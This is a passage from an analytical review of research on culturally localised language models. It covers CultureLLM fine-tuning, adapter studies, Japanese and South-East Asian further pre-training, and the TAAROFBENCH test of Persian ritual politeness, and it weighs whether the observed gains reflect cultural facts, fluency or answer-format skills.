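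Fine-tuning on the 50 original questions alone improved some tasks and harmed others. Adding reworded versions, which contain no new information about what anyone believes, improved most tasks, although performance fell again beyond 500 samples. Li and colleagues suggest that 500 samples are enough for GPT-3.5 to understand the knowledge in the original questions. Varied repetition may fix an opinion more firmly, but it also gives the model more practice at a skill unrelated to culture, replying briefly with one of the options offered.

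The survey questions ask "Do you agree?", so the model learns to answer as if giving its own opinion. The Arabic model therefore learns to express a view that most Jordanians and Iraqis hold, rather than learning that most of them hold it. This is closer to the default explanation than to the knowledge or skill explanation.

### Tests of offensive language

Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 data sets with 68,607 texts in total. In nearly all the data sets, the task is to judge whether a text is offensive, hateful, abusive, biased, threatening or spam. In a typical prompt, the model must reply "OFF" or "NOT_OFF" without explanation. The main measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the offensive texts and avoids flagging harmless ones.

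On average, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and were about level with GPT-4. CultureLLM-One beat GPT-3.5 by just over 4%. The gains were largest for English, Chinese and Spanish, while Korean showed no obvious gain.

Recognising an insult in a Turkish tweet can take cultural knowledge, but these data sets measure it only loosely. Several concern spam, and one counted under Korean culture consists of English-language Reddit posts. None of the 50 survey questions is about which words people find offensive. Li and colleagues argue that the survey reflects a society's norms and tolerance, and that this could inform judgements about hate speech, but they do not show that a model makes this connection.

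Fine-tuning may have raised scores simply by making the models more decisive. In the published examples, GPT-3.5 often considered several perspectives, appealed for respect or replied that it could not judge a sentence without context, while the fine-tuned models mostly gave a clear verdict. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the opinions that the models learned. But training on several hundred examples of committing to one option could make a model more decisive whatever the opinions were, which helps in a test that accepts only a one-word verdict. Fine-tuning another copy on the same questions with shuffled answers would help separate the two effects.

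A smaller test used 65 open-ended questions, which GPT-4 wrote on the survey's seven topics. Gemini Pro compared the answers of GPT-3.5 and each CultureLLM model and chose the one "more socially aligned" with the culture. Li and colleagues then calculated

WinRate = (choices for CultureLLM − choices for GPT-3.5) / 65.

The result was positive for eight cultures, ranging from 0.215 for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish to 0.615 for Korean, and slightly negative for Turkish, at −0.062. Korean has the best result here but one of the worst in classification, which suggests that the two tests measure different things. Because the questions cover the same topics as the training data, a model could win by repeating opinions it had just learned. None of the tests concerned emotion, so they do not directly support claims about emotional conversation.

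Li and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' other abilities. They used BIG-Bench Hard, which contains reasoning and language tasks, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Scores mostly held up. When they repeated the method with Llama-2-70B, the GSM8K score stayed at 56.8, and the average on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 51.2 to 53.3. They speculate that cultural data may be latently related to general reasoning, but the average could also have risen because the model followed the required answer format better. Neither test contains cultural facts, so the results don't show whether the Turkish model knows more or less about Turkey than GPT-3.5 does.

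### Adding Wikipedia to the prompt

Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a Wikipedia passage about the relevant culture before each question, and it scored about the same as it did without the passage. The fine-tuned CultureLLM models beat GPT-3.5 with the passage by 7.94%, so the benefit of fine-tuning seems to come from something other than extra facts.

The passages, however, have almost no bearing on the task. The Bengali one mentions that Dhaka became the capital of Mughal Bengal, and the German one covers the Jastorf culture and Tacitus. The Portuguese one describes Portugal from prehistory to its World Heritage Sites, but the Portuguese test comments come from Brazil, and memorising these passages would not help a reader recognise a Brazilian insult.

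The comparison therefore shows that general history does not help a model detect offensive language. Relevant facts, such as a glossary of slurs or a note on which topics cause offence, might still help. Relevant notes did help in the *ArtECulture* study.

### The same method on open models

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the CultureLLM method to three families of open models and added Greek as a tenth culture. For each culture they trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Each adapter can run on texts from any culture. The researchers also counted invalid answers, such as replies that repeat a tweet instead of judging it.

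| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Invalid answers before (%) | Invalid answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, not instruction-tuned | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 40.4 | 39.2 | 13.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-IT | 49.1 | 48.5 | 9.4 | 0 |

("IT" marks an instruction-tuned model. Another table in the paper gives somewhat lower starting rates of invalid answers for Gemma and Qwen.)

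Only the Llama model without instruction tuning improved after training on survey answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that this training makes models better at following instructions but does not necessarily improve their understanding of cultural values. The results for the three instruction-tuned models support this, because those models gave far fewer invalid answers after training but still did slightly worse.

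When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained a single adapter on all ten cultures' survey answers, Llama-3.1-8B-IT scored 34.6, compared with 28.0 for separate adapters. This also suggests that an adapter doesn't work by learning one culture's outlook, since mixing in nine others should then have weakened it. With GPT-3.5, however, Li and colleagues had found that separate models did better than the combined one.

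Adilazuarda and colleagues then tested every adapter on every culture's texts. If the adapters had specialised by culture, the matching adapter would have scored highest on each culture's texts, with the Korean adapter best on Korean texts, for example. Llama-3.1-8B-IT showed almost no such pattern. The Spanish adapter was the best of the ten on eight test sets, including the Arabic, Bengali and German ones. The Arabic adapter's score on Arabic texts was only 42% of the Spanish adapter's.

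### Measuring distinctiveness

To put a number on the diagonal pattern, Adilazuarda and colleagues define a cultural distinctiveness score, C-DIST. Let M_ij be the F1 score of the adapter for culture i on texts from culture j. For n cultures,

C-DIST = (1/n) × Σ_i (M_ii / max_j M_ji).

In words, the calculation divides each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score that any adapter achieves on that culture, and averages the results. An invented example with three cultures shows how it works:

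| Adapter | Korean texts | Spanish texts | Turkish texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Spanish | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Turkish | 35 | 36 | 32 |

On Korean texts, the Korean adapter scores 40 and the best adapter scores 50, a ratio of 0.80. The Spanish adapter is the best on Spanish texts, so its ratio is 1. On Turkish texts, the Turkish adapter scores 32 and the best adapter scores 40, a ratio of 0.80. The C-DIST is the average of these three ratios, 0.87.

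A high C-DIST can mean either that the adapters specialise correctly or that they hardly differ. If all three adapters were identical, each would equal the best score on its own culture, and C-DIST would be a perfect 1. With survey data, Qwen has a C-DIST of 0.92 and Llama-3.1-8B-IT has 0.76, but Qwen's F1 score moved by less than a point, so its adapters may have changed very little.

A fairer check compares each culture's own adapter with the average of the others. In the example, the Korean adapter trails the other two by 2.5 points on Korean texts, the Spanish adapter leads by 12 on Spanish texts, and the Turkish adapter trails by 6 on Turkish texts. The average lead is only 1.2 points, so the result is much less impressive than it looks from the 0.87.

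### Survey answers, articles and scenarios

Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers lack the context a model needs to act on a value, so they tried two other kinds of training data: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday etiquette. In one story set in Britain, Elena texts Tom before visiting and asks whether she should leave by a certain time, and the model has to decide whether her behaviour is socially acceptable.

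The comparison is a rough test of what a model lacks. The articles should help if it lacks facts, and the stories should help more if it needs to see how norms apply in particular situations. Each cell below gives the F1 score on offensive language, then C-DIST, then the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B-IT | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Qwen2.5-7B-IT |
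|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29.6 / 0.76 / 42.8 | 39.2 / 0.81 / 45.3 | 48.1 / 0.92 / 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 / 0.81 / 26.3 | 36.7 / 0.83 / 8.2 | 44.2 / 0.89 / 58.3 |
| NormAd | 38.4 / 0.85 / 19.6 | 37.1 / 0.79 / 8.1 | 48.3 / 0.91 / 65.6 |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 31.2 / 0.78 / 49.0 | 37.3 / 0.80 / 47.1 | 46.0 / 0.90 / 68.2 |
| Survey + NormAd | 40.9 / 0.89 / 50.4 | 40.0 / 0.83 / 55.2 | 47.7 / 0.94 / 67.5 |
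| All three | 38.2 / 0.76 / 52.6 | 37.9 / 0.73 / 64.9 | 44.1 / 0.86 / 67.3 |

(The survey-only F1 scores for Llama and Qwen differ slightly from those in the earlier table because the paper reports two sets of figures.)

NormAd produces a higher F1 score than Wikipedia in all three families, both alone and combined with survey answers, by 0.4 to 9.8 points. This is the study's best evidence for the value of situated examples.

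Compared with the untuned models, Llama rose from 30.0 to 40.9 with survey answers and NormAd, but no training data lifted Gemma above its original 40.4 or Qwen above its 49.1. In those two families, the scenarios mostly lowered scores less than the articles did. In every family, using all three sources gave a lower F1 score than using only survey answers and NormAd, so adding more cultural material did not reliably help.

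Llama may have gained most because it started with a low score and many invalid answers. Fewer invalid answers cannot explain the whole improvement. With NormAd added to the survey training, Llama's invalid rate fell only from 10.8% to 8.9%, while its F1 score rose by 11 points. The model may have become better at applying norms. It may also have benefited from practice on a similar task, since judging whether Elena behaved acceptably resembles judging whether a tweet is acceptable.

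The two kinds of data also differ in ways unrelated to the contrast between facts and behaviour. The NormAd training set contains about 390,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the Wikipedia set about 87,000. For Arabic, the NormAd set is more than eleven times as large. The Wikipedia articles describe England, Portugal and Spain, but the tests cover the United States, Brazil, and Argentina and Mexico, respectively. NormAd also contains many explicit facts, because each story comes with background on local etiquette, a rule of thumb and an explanation. The Egyptian background, for instance, includes the fact that showing the sole of one's shoe is impolite. An improvement after NormAd training could therefore come from better factual knowledge of manners.

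C-DIST rose for Llama too, from 0.76 with survey answers to 0.89 with NormAd added, and Adilazuarda and colleagues take this as a sign of clearer cultural separation. Their published grids allow the fairer check described above. The next table, which is not in their paper, shows each adapter's score as a share of the best score on the same test set, averaged over the ten cultures.

| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B-IT | Own culture's adapter (C-DIST) | Other nine adapters | Difference | Test sets where the own adapter is best |
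|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.72 | +0.04 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey + NormAd | 0.89 | 0.81 | +0.08 | 1 of 10 |

NormAd increases the matching adapter's advantage from 4 to 8 percentage points, but about two thirds of the rise in C-DIST occurs because the other adapters also move closer to the best score. Wikipedia raises C-DIST slightly but removes the advantage. Even with NormAd, the matching adapter is the only top scorer on just one test set, the Spanish one. Most of what these adapters learned therefore seems to apply to any culture's texts.

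### Lost knowledge or lost format?

Adilazuarda and colleagues used MMLU to check whether cultural training interferes with factual knowledge. After survey training, the average score fell from 35.1 to 33.6 for the Llama model without instruction tuning and from 45.4 to 42.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-IT. The paper's text describes the second change as an improvement, but its table shows a fall. Scores for the first model's individual adapters ranged from 19.7 for Turkish to 48.7 for Bengali.

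A change in answering habits, such as a preference for one letter, is a more likely cause of this variation than a loss or gain of knowledge. The ten adapters learned from the same survey questions and differed only in the answers. Turkish opinions about parents and immigration should not erase a model's knowledge of biology, nor should Bengali opinions add to it.

The scores after training on NormAd alone are even harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B-IT scored 19.6 and Gemma 8.1, but 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid. Both models had learned to continue cultural stories and often no longer replied with a letter. Code in the paper's appendix also records an unreadable reply as "A", so the score depends partly on how often "A" is correct. Only 10% of Qwen's answers were invalid, and it still scored 65.6.

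Adding survey questions to NormAd eliminated the invalid answers and brought Llama to 50.4 and Gemma to 55.2. Fifty opinion questions and their rewordings give a model practice in choosing from a list of options, but they are very unlikely to restore forgotten biology. Adilazuarda and colleagues also think weaker instruction following probably caused the low scores. MMLU therefore cannot establish how much these models forgot, and it contains too little cultural material to show whether they learned any facts about a culture.

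### Effects on other groups

Some research from 2026 examines what happens to everyone else when developers tune a model towards one group. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. The question was how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They asked it 100 times for each profile and compared the spread of answers with that of real respondents, using

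distance = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k from 1 to 9,

where F(k) is the share of answers at or below k. The distance is 0 if the two spreads match, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10.

Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the survey answers of the five groups it had matched worst, all of them American. Although the training data left out every question about religion, the distance for these groups on the question about God fell by 16.8% on average. They interpret this as cultural patterns transferring from one topic to another.

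The results for other countries suggest that the training changed the model's default answers more than it improved its understanding of Americans. The distance for Slovak groups fell by 10.4%, but for Chinese groups it rose by 50.2%. Americans and Slovaks rate the importance of God at 6.7 and 6.4 on average, while Chinese respondents rate it at 2.8. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the training pushed the model's answers upwards for everyone. This happened even though every prompt named the person's country, which gave the model the cue it needed to treat Chinese people differently.

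Fine-tuning worked even less well on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model. After Czolgowski and Iyasele trained it on the answers of five Chinese groups, its distance from those groups grew by 13.9% on average, although this change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its distance from American groups shrank by 13.5%. All these results come from a single question, and results on other topics might differ.

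Survey answers can also change after training that has little to do with surveys. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 2,000 sentences at a time from Wikipedia, the Bible, the Quran or news articles. They then tested it on fill-in-the-blank versions of World Values Survey questions in 13 languages. Between 7% and 35% of answers changed after training on Wikipedia or news, and between 9% and 43% after training on scripture. Choenni and colleagues suggest the content of the training text may not be the main cause. A study that reports a shift in values after cultural fine-tuning therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

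*Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l’adaptation des grands modèles de langues* (Le Bellier, 2026), a French study, trained models on everyday facts instead of opinions and found a much clearer benefit for the target culture. Le Bellier adapted OLMo-7B-Instruct separately to Spain, Mexico, China, South Korea, Iran and Algeria. The training questions were multiple-choice, such as one about a common snack for preschool children in Spain, and the wrong options came from other countries' answers. Le Bellier kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short sequence of numerical vectors. These vectors come before the input in prompt-tuning and act at every layer of the network in prefix-tuning.

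With prompt-tuning, accuracy on the target culture rose by about 11 percentage points on average. It rose from 55.1% to 72.6% for Algeria and from 74.2% to 80.6% for Spain. Accuracy on the other five cultures rose by about 1 point on average, and for Iran it mostly fell. With prefix-tuning, the gains were about 12 points on the target culture and 5 on the others. For both methods, the version adapted to a culture was the best on that culture in all six cases. Survey training did not produce this diagonal pattern. Standard deviations across repeated runs were roughly 2 to 12 points, so the smaller gains on other cultures are uncertain.

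These gains probably came from the model using its stored knowledge of Algeria better, or learning which options tend to look Algerian, rather than from learning the facts in the test. Le Bellier kept whole question templates out of the training data, so a model trained on the question about snacks in one country was never tested on that question for another. Prompt-tuning also trained only 0.001% as many parameters as the model contains, which leaves little room for new facts. The questions name the country, so a missing cue about the country cannot explain the original errors.

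Part of the gain may still come from learning the multiple-choice format. Le Bellier tested this by training on the same kind of questions with the country's name removed, and accuracy fell to between 42% and 54%, lower than the original model's. She concludes that practice with the format is not enough. But without a country, a question about children's snacks has no single right answer, since each of the four options is right somewhere, so training on such questions rewards guessing. A better control would use multiple-choice questions with definite answers on a subject unrelated to culture.

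## What further training on local text changes

Further pre-training should be the form of localisation most likely to add facts, because it gives a model far more local text than fine-tuning on surveys or etiquette stories does. Developers have made Japanese models by continuing to train English ones on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese. Even the lower figure is about 46,000 times the size of the NormAd training set.

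### Two kinds of ability in 35 models

The best evidence for the knowledge explanation comes from Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*. They asked what a model learns from Japanese text that it could not learn from English. They compared 35 models: 11 English, 4 multilingual, 5 trained from scratch on data with a large share of Japanese, and 15 made by further pre-training existing models, mostly English ones in the same set. They gave each model 19 tests, 10 in Japanese and 9 in English.

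Saito and colleagues first calculated how strongly the models' scores on each pair of tests correlate. Scores in English and Japanese correlate at 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for writing code. A model that is good at arithmetic in English is therefore almost always good at it in Japanese, with or without much Japanese training. The pattern is different for questions about Japanese history, geography and society. Scores on one set of these questions, NIILC, correlate negatively with scores on most of the English tests.

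Principal component analysis condenses these patterns into a few "ability factors". Saito and colleagues rescaled every test to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gave each model 19 comparable results. The first component is the weighted sum of those results that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A model's score on a component is

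score = Σ_j (weight of test j × the model's rescaled result on test j).

A component's weights on the tests indicate what it measures. The first component accounts for 65% of the variation and weights most tests about equally, so Saito and colleagues call it general ability. The second accounts for 15%, and its only large weights are on two sets of questions about Japan and a test of translation from English into Japanese. The third accounts for 7% and mainly reflects arithmetic and code.

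They then compared these factors with the computation that developers had spent on each language, which they approximated as

budget for a language = number of parameters × number of training tokens in that language.

Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which an estimated 15 billion were Japanese. Llama 3 Swallow 8B was made by training it further on 100 billion more Japanese tokens. This increased the total training data by less than 1% but multiplied the Japanese data by nearly eight.

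General ability correlates at 0.92 with the logarithm of the English budget. The Japanese factor correlates at 0.78 with the logarithm of the Japanese budget, but at only 0.16 with that of the English budget. Leaving out the 15 further-trained models does not change the 0.78 correlation, so it does not depend on further training. Accuracy on NIILC differs by about 40 percentage points between the models with the lowest and highest scores on the Japanese factor.

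This conflicts with any general claim that localised models have no advantage in facts. But the Japanese factor does not measure only factual knowledge, because it also includes translation into Japanese, which is a skill. Both sets of questions about Japan also require a written answer, which a program marks by the characters it shares with the correct one, whereas the academic questions are multiple choice and the arithmetic problems require only a number. An English model might know who founded a temple but fail to write the name in Japanese, so the factor may partly measure the ability to write Japanese.

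### Japanese models and their bases

Takase and Honda (2026) provide a check on this in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, which compares four Japanese models directly with their base models. One of its three tests of knowledge about Japan is a multiple-choice set taken from JMMLU. JAQKET is another set of questions about Japan. The last column gives scores on school mathematics in Japanese.

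| Localised model | Base model | NIILC | JMMLU, Japanese culture | JAQKET | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.7 → 58.3 | 71.6 → 85.7 | 27.5 → 65.5 | 53.2 → 60.0 |
| ABEJA 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.8 → 42.5 | 84.3 → 90.9 | 49.9 → 70.5 | 76.0 → 32.8 |
| ELYZA 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.8 → 36.2 | 84.3 → 87.3 | 49.9 → 61.7 | 76.0 → 69.2 |
| Bakeneko 32B | Qwen2.5-32B, not instruction-tuned | 35.4 → 32.3 | 84.3 → 83.5 | 48.4 → 51.2 | 82.4 → 84.0 |

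Swallow made half as many errors as its base model on the multiple-choice questions, which did not require it to write any Japanese, so better writing cannot explain its whole gain. A general improvement cannot explain ABEJA's results either, because its mathematics score fell by more than half while its scores on Japan rose.

These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the Japanese text, because developers gave all four models new instruction tuning afterwards. Instruction tuning alone lowered Qwen's NIILC score from 35.4 to 26.8, presumably without erasing what it knew about Japan. ELYZA's 9-point gain on that test almost disappears if the baseline is the version of Qwen without instruction tuning. On JAQKET the two versions of Qwen differ by less than 2 points, so the gains of 12 points for ELYZA and 21 for ABEJA are more reliable. Japanese training does not always bring a clear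 improvement. Bakeneko scored slightly lower than its base on NIILC and on the multiple-choice questions, and only about 3 points higher on JAQKET.

Takase and Honda also found that scores on questions about Japan rise with the logarithm of the Japanese training budget. Models built from scratch and further-trained models follow roughly the same trend, which explains 57% of the variation. Sarashina2.2, which has only 3 billion parameters but was trained on a large share of Japanese text, scored 52.0 on NIILC and 68.2 on JAQKET, well above both versions of Qwen, which are ten times its size. It did far worse than Qwen on an English academic test.

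In a survey of earlier work, Saito and colleagues list four studies, covering Basque, Hindi and Japanese, that also report better answers to questions about local matters after further pre-training. But further training does not always help. The Indian model Sarvam-M scored well below its base model on Indian social norms.

### South-East Asian models

SEA-HELM is a set of tests for South-East Asian languages that native speakers helped to write or translate. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare several further pre-trained models with their bases before either had received instruction tuning, so further pre-training is the main difference within each pair. The average score rose from 49.1 to 55.2 for Gemma 2 9B, from 40.3 to 45.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55.5 to 58.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. But each average combines translation, summarising, reasoning and several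 other tasks, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from knowing local facts and how much from better command of the languages.

The technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from the research programme AI Singapore, gives separate results for culture and conversation. Its larger model has 120 billion parameters and was developed from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Most questions in the cultural test are about how local things and practices relate to one another. The scores run from 0 to 100, where 0 is the score expected from guessing.

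| Language | Culture, base | Culture, localised | Conversation, base | Conversation, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 79.2 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 | 83.1 | 83.1 |

(Burmese has no conversation score. The published Indonesian conversation scores are identical to those for another task, probably by mistake, so the table leaves them out.)

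Across these five languages, the cultural score rose by 17.6 points on average and the conversation score by 2.4. Most of the conversation gain comes from Tamil, which the base model handled badly in general. Localisation improved cultural knowledge and left conversation almost unchanged, which at first sight is the reverse of what Lv and colleagues would expect.

But the conversation test has little to do with social skill. Susanto and colleagues adapted it from an English benchmark with two turns per item. In one Indonesian item, the model has to describe a vivid character and then revise the description so that every sentence alludes to a famous book or historical event. In their version, a judge considers accuracy, relevance and coherence, and a model could pass without having to decline a favour or comfort a friend.

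The Filipino cultural score comes closer to measuring conduct because it includes KALAHI, a set of 150 everyday situations written with Filipino speakers. In one, a customer asks for a shirt in size XL and the shop assistant only raises and lowers her eyebrows, which the model should recognise as a yes. AI Singapore added a version in which models write their own responses. However, the published Filipino score combines KALAHI with the more factual test, so the source of the 19-point gain is unclear.

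The cause of the gains is also uncertain. AI Singapore first trained the model on 33.5 billion tokens of instructions, reasoning, code and translations, with comparatively little ordinary web text. It then trained the model to imitate a much larger NVIDIA model and merged the result with the original Nemotron. The first stage contained no dedicated Filipino material, so the Filipino gain must come from later training or from other languages. The smaller SEA-LION model received 150 billion tokens in the first stage, over four times as many, but its cultural score in these five languages was only about 6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano's. The amount of local text alone therefore does not explain the results.

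### Knowing more, or reading better

A model may answer more questions about Greece after training on Greek text simply because it reads Greek better. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two effects in 13 languages and about 80 models. They put questions about a particular region to each model in the local language and in English, and did the same with questions that need no local knowledge. To allow for differences in difficulty, they used the formula

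P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

On this scale, a rise in ability of 0.4 takes a model from a 50% chance of answering correctly to about 60%. They then calculated

KnowledgeGap = (local − English ability on regional questions) − (local − English ability on general questions).

The second bracket measures how much worse a model performs in the local language, and subtracting it leaves any advantage that language has specifically for retrieving local facts. The result is positive for 98% of the model-language pairs in the paper's main comparison. Models often store more knowledge about a place than their answers in its language suggest, because their command of the language is weak.

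Five of the models were each adapted to one language. The KnowledgeGap was larger than in general models by 0.32 and 0.44 for two Greek models, and by 0.40 for a Polish one. It was smaller by 0.16 for the Persian model PersianMind and the Arabic model AceGPT-v2. All five improved in the local language relative to English on both kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Greek and Polish models gained cultural knowledge, while the Persian and Arabic ones mainly gained fluency.

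The second conclusion is stronger than the KnowledgeGap can support. If a model learned a fact well enough to recall it in both languages, both of its regional scores would rise and the KnowledgeGap would stay the same. PersianMind could therefore have learned a good deal about Iran without changing its KnowledgeGap. Each model is also compared with the average of general models in the same language rather than with its own base model.

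Results for Chinese are more directly relevant to FACET because the six Chinese-developed models tested come from the Qwen and GLM families, which also appear in FACET. The KnowledgeGap averages 1.44 for these six models and 0.74 for the others. The Chinese-developed models seem to have better access to facts about China through Chinese than the others do, so those in FACET may have a factual advantage.

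### Why the skill explanation survives

None of this refutes the skill explanation. Saito and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models to isolate the effect of pre-training, and none of their 19 tests involves replying to a person. Knowing when a shogun ruled is also of little use to someone comforting a grieving colleague. The results show that localised models can have more facts, but not whether those facts help in conversation.

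Many tests labelled "pragmatic" measure a different ability, so they don't fill the gap. One item in SEA-HELM states that Tono bought some pans in a shop and asks whether Tini can still buy pans there. The answer depends on what "some" implies and requires no knowledge of Indonesian manners.

Korean research comes closer to measuring socio-pragmatic competence. The telecommunications company KT has its own K-Pragmatics test, which covers honorifics, proverbs and inferences that depend on Korean social settings. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) presents results on this and other tests, and reports that KT's model leads on every benchmark about Korean society and culture. However, KT wrote some of the tests, and a lead over rival models does not show how much localisation contributed.

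*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) describes an earlier study of whether models grasp what a speaker implies. GPT-4 did well, but HyperCLOVA X, a model tailored to Korean, did better on questions specific to Korean. This result fits both the skill explanation and the knowledge explanation, since a model may need to know a Korean convention before it can infer the implied meaning. This study, too, compared a localised model with competitors instead of its own base model.

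### What each kind of training can add

The content of local text is another reason not to equate further pre-training with learning facts. *LLM-jp* (2024) describes a Japanese project to build open models. The project's first collection of Japanese text contains 1 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 136 billion from filtered web pages. Wikipedia makes up less than 1% of this text, and the web pages can include advice columns, arguments and apologies.

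Some developers deliberately supply both facts and examples of local speech. *NileChat* (2025) assembled 98.57 billion words for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, including English, French, mathematics and code to preserve the base model's abilities. The local part included news articles and the results of web searches for 11,000 cultural concepts, both good sources of facts. It also included text that another model wrote in the voice of local personas, using dialect expressions.

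CultureLLM's few hundred survey answers can hardly add many facts, whereas billions of words of local text can add them on a large scale, along with examples of local conduct. CultureLLM is therefore a poor guide to Doubao or Kimi-K2, whose developers probably had far more Chinese text to train on. Even if CultureLLM improved without gaining any facts, part of those models' success could still come from stored knowledge.

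## Ritual politeness as a test of scripts

Taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, tests a model's conduct more directly than questions about history and geography do, because the model has to respond as a participant in an exchange.

### Why taarof suits the question

When a taxi driver refuses the fare out of ritual politeness, a passenger who takes the refusal literally gives the wrong reply. The right response also depends on roles and setting. When a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers some to an employee, the employee should at first decline. When an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, the chief executive should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful. A rule such as "refuse the first offer" would therefore give the wrong response in the second case, even though both cases involve a drink offered at work.

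For TAAROFBENCH, the 450-scenario benchmark in *We Politely Insist*, the researchers identified 30 types of taarof in academic and cultural sources, such as playing down a compliment or giving the best seat to the most senior person. They wrote original scenarios, and GPT-4 produced two variants of each, changing details such as the place but keeping the norm. Five native speakers reviewed the results. Each scenario has six parts:

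I = {E, R_u, R_m, C, U, A_exp}

E is the environment, R_u and R_m are the roles of the user and the model, C is the background, and U is the user's opening remark. A_exp is the conduct Iranians would expect. The model being tested does not receive A_exp. GPT-4 receives it and judges whether the model's reply meets it. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 94%.

About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof and 30% for directness, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. The scenarios cover three stages of the ritual. In 43.9% of cases the model should start it (initiation). In 25.5% it should recognise a remark as a formula and respond accordingly, for instance by politely refusing an invitation (recognition). In 30.6% it should answer taarof with taarof, as the taxi passenger does (reciprocation). The model gives only one reply per scenario, so the benchmark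 tests single moves of a script and never requires a model to judge whether a third offer is sincere.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that the benchmark covers too little of Persian culture to measure cultural alignment in general. That is fair, but the narrow focus helps test a claim about scripts, since adding questions about food or architecture would mix tests of recall with tests of conduct.

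### Polite replies that break the rules

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, all now several generations old. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. One group was heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language but generally grew up outside the country.

| | Correct where taarof is called for (%) | Correct where directness is called for (%) |
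|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |

The models did no better than people unfamiliar with the custom, but the human scores do not measure knowledge alone. Some non-Iranians avoided the expected reply because it would have felt rude or insincere to them. Others took a ritual phrase literally. When a host said "I won't take no for an answer", one participant replied "Excuse me? I said no!"

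All the models did best with gifts and worst with requests and compliments. Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also includes refusing a gift at first, so the researchers suggest that multilingual training text contains more examples of this custom.

Most of the replies that failed were still courteous. Polite Guard, an open classifier from Intel, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore rated polite despite failing to meet those expectations. In one, a colleague offers some of their lunch, and the model thanks them warmly and says it would love to try some. The same problem could affect any judge that works from general criteria, including Gemini in the FACET study.

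A model can also give the expected reply for the wrong reason. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 46.4% and 32.7%. Some replies insisted on paying because men customarily pay for women, although the norm in these scenarios applies to everyone. If a test scores only outward conduct, a model can pass by following a different script from the one being tested.

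### Dorna and its base model

Part AI built Dorna by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on Persian data, so the two models form a matched pair. In situations that called for taarof, Dorna scored 40.7% and Llama 3 scored 41.7%, so localisation did not measurably improve use of the script.

The one-point difference is too small to show that localisation did harm either. Llama 3's score varies by more than that within the paper. Before the training experiments described below, it scored 37.2% on the test scenarios and 39.4% on the training scenarios, which combine to about 39% for the whole benchmark, not 41.7%. The variation is probably because the researchers left each model's randomness at its default setting.

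Dorna's training data may have contained few examples of the ritual. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a study of short-answer questions on Persian culture, describes Dorna as fine-tuned on Persian instructions. Such data typically pair a task with its answer, and presumably include few conversations in which a host presses food on a guest.

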